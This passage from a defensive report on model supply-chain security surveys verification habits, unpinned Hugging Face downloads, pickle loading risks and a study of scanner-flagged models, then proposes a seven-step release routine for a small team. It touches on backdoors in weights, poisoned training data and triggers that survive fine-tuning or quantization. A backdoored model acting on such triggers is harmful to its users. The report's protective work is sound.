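About 12% of users did nothing to verify a model's origin. The three most common verification methods would not reveal that someone had replaced the files in a trusted repository.

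When asked to pick their top three risks, 42% of users chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims, while only 19% of users and 22% of publishers chose security flaws in the weights or code. The concern about performance is sensible, because a model can easily break without an attacker.

Only 5% to 7% of the people invited took part, and they described their own habits, so they may look more careful than they are. Of the publishers, 64% release one to five models a year, so many may work on a similar scale to the pair, but a large company can also publish that few.

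### What public repositories show

Very few projects pin the models they download. For *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's transformers library. They rated 1,618 of these unsafe, 48 partly safe and two safe. They counted a download as unsafe unless it specified a full commit hash, so a version label such as "v1.0.0" was not enough. The count is undated and covers popular projects, which may have more maintainers than a small team's project. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) also treats unpinned models as a reliability fault.

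Pickle is becoming less common in new repositories, but people still download it a great deal. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of pickle repositories from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Some of these repositories also offer safetensors, so the figures don't show how many people opened a pickle. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Kellas and colleagues. These repositories included over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

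Records of how people made their models are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but three of the five fields in one category were empty for nearly every model, which makes the score hard to interpret. The individual fields are more informative: about 73% of the models had a licence, 39% named a dataset and 25% gave training settings.

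Missing records can also spoil an experiment. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compared a 4-bit model with a 16-bit one but couldn't confirm that both came from the same revision, so it couldn't attribute the differences to quantization alone.

### The October 2026 study of vulnerable models

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces what happens to models after a scanner has flagged them. It counts a model as vulnerable if it is listed in Protect AI's public database, which contained 16,977 Hugging Face models in January 2026. The database covers files that may run code when opened, unsafe operations while the model runs, and backdoors built into a model's architecture, but not backdoors that come from poisoned training data. A listing doesn't prove that a model is harmful, because Protect AI's open-source scanner sometimes flags harmless ones.

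The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of every listed model. They used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the listed ones and hosted applications (Spaces) whose code mentions them.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
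| Models tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, so many of the mentions pose little danger to users. The next was a sentiment classifier from the account lxyuan, with 594 mentions in 449 repositories. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors. A team that keeps its base model's file format without thinking about it passes the risk on to its own users.

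To study how projects used the models, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker and turned the code into a graph of how data moves through it. A search for recurring patterns around the marker produced 809, which they reduced to four types of use:

- The code passes the name straight to a loading function.
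- The code stores the name in a variable first.
- The name passes through one of the project's own functions.
- A condition decides whether to download or load the model.

None of the patterns checked the model's hash or origin. The conditions covered practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

This result is limited because the search kept only the most common patterns for each library and could have missed a check that few projects use. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs, which would have hidden a pinned commit hash. A team might also check its files in a separate script, which this method would not connect to the model's name.

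The researchers then looked for code that loaded a model in a way that could trigger the flaw listed for it. They found 554 such places, and 553 met the conditions for the flaw. Most involved pickle. Of these, 272 used functions the study classed as having no safeguard, and 261 left out or turned off a safeguard. The other 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow. The researchers also found 48 places where a project explicitly allowed remote code.

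An omitted setting is not always dangerous. The study counts a call to `torch.load` without `weights_only` as unsafe, but PyTorch 2.6 and later use the restricted loader by default, so some of the 553 places may be safe on an up-to-date machine. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run the code, and they describe their results as possible exposure, not confirmed attacks. Their search also missed private projects and programs that assemble a model's name while running, so there may be unsafe places they didn't count.

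### Why people skip checks

Several explanations are plausible, but researchers have mostly measured the conditions that might discourage checking. They haven't shown how much each one affects behaviour.

| Possible reason | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 64% of publishers often or always lacked time for full documentation (Ajibode and colleagues) | They skip security checks for the same reason |
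| Trust in the hub | Most people surveyed felt more comfortable with a hub that runs scanners (Digregorio and colleagues) | They check less as a result |
| Unclear warnings | PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (Qin and colleagues) | People learn to ignore warnings |
| Tools that favour convenience | The datasets library doesn't check file hashes by default (Nguyen and colleagues) | Most users never change the default |
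| Large files | Hashing a model of about the pair's size took only seconds in Kliukovkin's tests | People expect it to take much longer |
| No separate reviewer | No figures for small teams | Mistakes pass because the person who made the files also approves them |

The PickleScan figure comes from files that Hugging Face had either marked "unsafe" or not scanned, so it may not apply to the hub as a whole.

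Large file size is a poor reason to skip checks. The programs behind *ASCENT* (2026), a research project on long texts, recompute the hash of every weight file before loading a model and stop if one doesn't match. One of those models takes up 15.2 GB, nearly as much as the pair's.

A team of two can easily fix the lack of a reviewer. The person who didn't prepare the release can do the final checks, using the written list of hashes and expected files.

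### A routine for two people

The steps below are ranked by how much harm they prevent and how much work they take. The software is free. The times are rough estimates because nobody seems to have measured them for a small team.

| Step | Time | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train in a disconnected container with no tokens or unrelated private files | Half a day once, then minutes | Theft of emails and credentials | An altered adapter, or code that escapes the container |
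| 2. Lock all packages with their hashes, and wait a week before using new releases | An hour once, then minutes | Hostile versions of real packages | Malware nobody notices within a week |
| 3. Use safetensors, leave remote code off and pin the full commit | 15 minutes | Code in model files, and later changes to the repository | Backdoors in the weights, and flaws in the loading library |
| 4. Compare the small files with IBM's, then test the finished package | Half a day at first, then an hour or two | Altered templates, failed merges, weaker refusals | Triggers that the tests don't include |
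| 5. Upload only listed files from the second computer, using a token for one repository | 30 minutes | Published secrets, and a stolen token that reaches other repositories | Emails the model has memorised |
| 6. Download the release and compare its hashes | 15 minutes plus the download | Missing or damaged files | Faults that were there before the upload |
| 7. Sign the release and record what went into it | An hour at first, then minutes | Replaced files, if users check the signature | Anything altered before signing |

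The first two steps come before any check of the model because the year's package attacks used the real names of popular packages, while Granite comes from a known publisher in safetensors format. A broken model is probably more likely than an attack, but the pair can correct it and publish a new version, whereas they can't recover stolen emails. If they have only one free day before they start, they should spend it on the first three steps.

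For step 3, the free code checker Bandit can find downloads that aren't pinned. Its rule *B615* requires a commit hash rather than a branch name or version label. Pinning also works only if the loading program applies it to every file. Before version 0.22.0, the inference engine vLLM could load some files, including GGUF weights and Python code, from the default revision even when the user had pinned another, according to Mondoo's *CVE 2026 47155*. This is another reason to run the final test with the network disconnected.

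A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. In the project behind *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), a script installed fixed package versions and then created a file to record that it had finished. The file was on permanent storage, but the packages disappeared at the end of each session. In later sessions, the script found the file, skipped the installation and reported success while the wrong versions were in use. The corrected script reads the installed versions. The pair's scripts should likewise recompute hashes every time instead of relying on a record that the files once passed.

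### Private experiments, company models and public releases

A private experiment with the customers' emails needs the first three steps, because a thief can steal the emails even if the pair never publish the model. If the experiment uses only public data, a container without private files is usually enough protection, and the pair can delete the container afterwards. They should still test the model before drawing conclusions from it.

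A model shared within a company also needs step 4, since colleagues may rely on its answers or connect it to other tools. The team should keep one approved copy and store its hashes where people who can edit the model can't change them. Signing is less urgent if few people can write to the storage. Someone needs to decide when colleagues should move to a new version.

A public release needs all seven steps, because the pair can't recall downloaded copies and don't know what strangers will connect the model to.

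### Who should carry the burden?

Publishers and users each tend to favour rules that would save them work. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, users wanted publishers to complete a standard model card and disclose what their models depend on. Publishers preferred consistent names and version numbers. Many respondents expected resistance to detailed bills of materials, and one publisher compared tracking every data source and library to counting grains of sand on a beach.

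The argument for checking models at the hub is that it receives every upload and can warn everyone at once. Tools for ordinary software already alert developers when a project depends on a package with a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues want similar warnings when a program requests a flagged model, because a script that downloads models automatically doesn't read labels on a website. But false alarms would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Hub protections have also long had gaps. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that many of Hugging Face's protections were incomplete or little used.

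Library developers can protect users who never read a warning. Nguyen and colleagues found that many machine-learning frameworks rely on the same few downloading and loading functions, so one safer default could protect thousands of projects. After the dispute over Python files that the transformers library saved without consent, CERT/CC recommended that libraries check for permission before they download or save remote code. But stricter defaults break some older models, and the flaws found in 2026 show that libraries can fail to enforce their own settings.

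Uploaders know the most about their models, and only they can say which data went into the training. One uploader's work can also save thousands of downloaders from repeating it. But attackers will lie, and honest uploaders may not do the work. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers weren't accepting the safetensors conversions that Hugging Face's tool proposed for their repositories. They may have had good reasons, since accepting new weights from an automated account is also risky.

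The same study advises downloaders to verify a model's authors and load the model in isolation. Only downloaders know what else is on their machines and what the model will be allowed to do, and they can protect themselves without anyone else's cooperation. But thousands of people have to repeat the same checks, and the evidence suggests that most won't.

Libraries should be mainly responsible for protecting users from code that runs when a model loads, because their defaults protect people who take no precautions. Hubs should make warnings readable by the programs that download models, and uploaders should provide safe formats and honest records. The pair still need to do their own testing and isolation, because these measures don't show whether a model works for their customers or keeps their emails safe.

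### How the routine compares with official guidance

The closest official guidance is NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, backed by agencies from eight countries. ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's cyber security centre, first published it on 16 October 2025, and NCSC New Zealand released it on 6 March 2026. The guidance links most of the risks to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards institute.

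The guidance supports most of the routine. It recommends safe file formats, checksums or signatures, minimal permissions for software, and a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. It also advises keeping outside data on an isolated system until someone has tested the data. The pair should do this if they add a public dataset.

The guidance asks for more paperwork than the routine does, including bills of materials, supplier assessments and an incident response plan. The pair could reasonably reduce the plan to one page that lists which tokens to revoke, how to withdraw the model and whom to notify. The guidance leaves each organisation to set its own priorities, which is difficult for a small team without a security specialist. ASD's ACSC also has a guide for small firms, *Artificial Intelligence for Small Business*, but it is an introduction to cloud-based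 AI tools and doesn't cover tuning and publishing a model.

The guidance suggests compressing or fine-tuning a model to reduce the risk from malicious changes. Either step can damage malware hidden in the weights, but some backdoors survive fine-tuning, and others become active only after fine-tuning or quantization. The pair will fine-tune and compress the model anyway, so they should test it again after each step.
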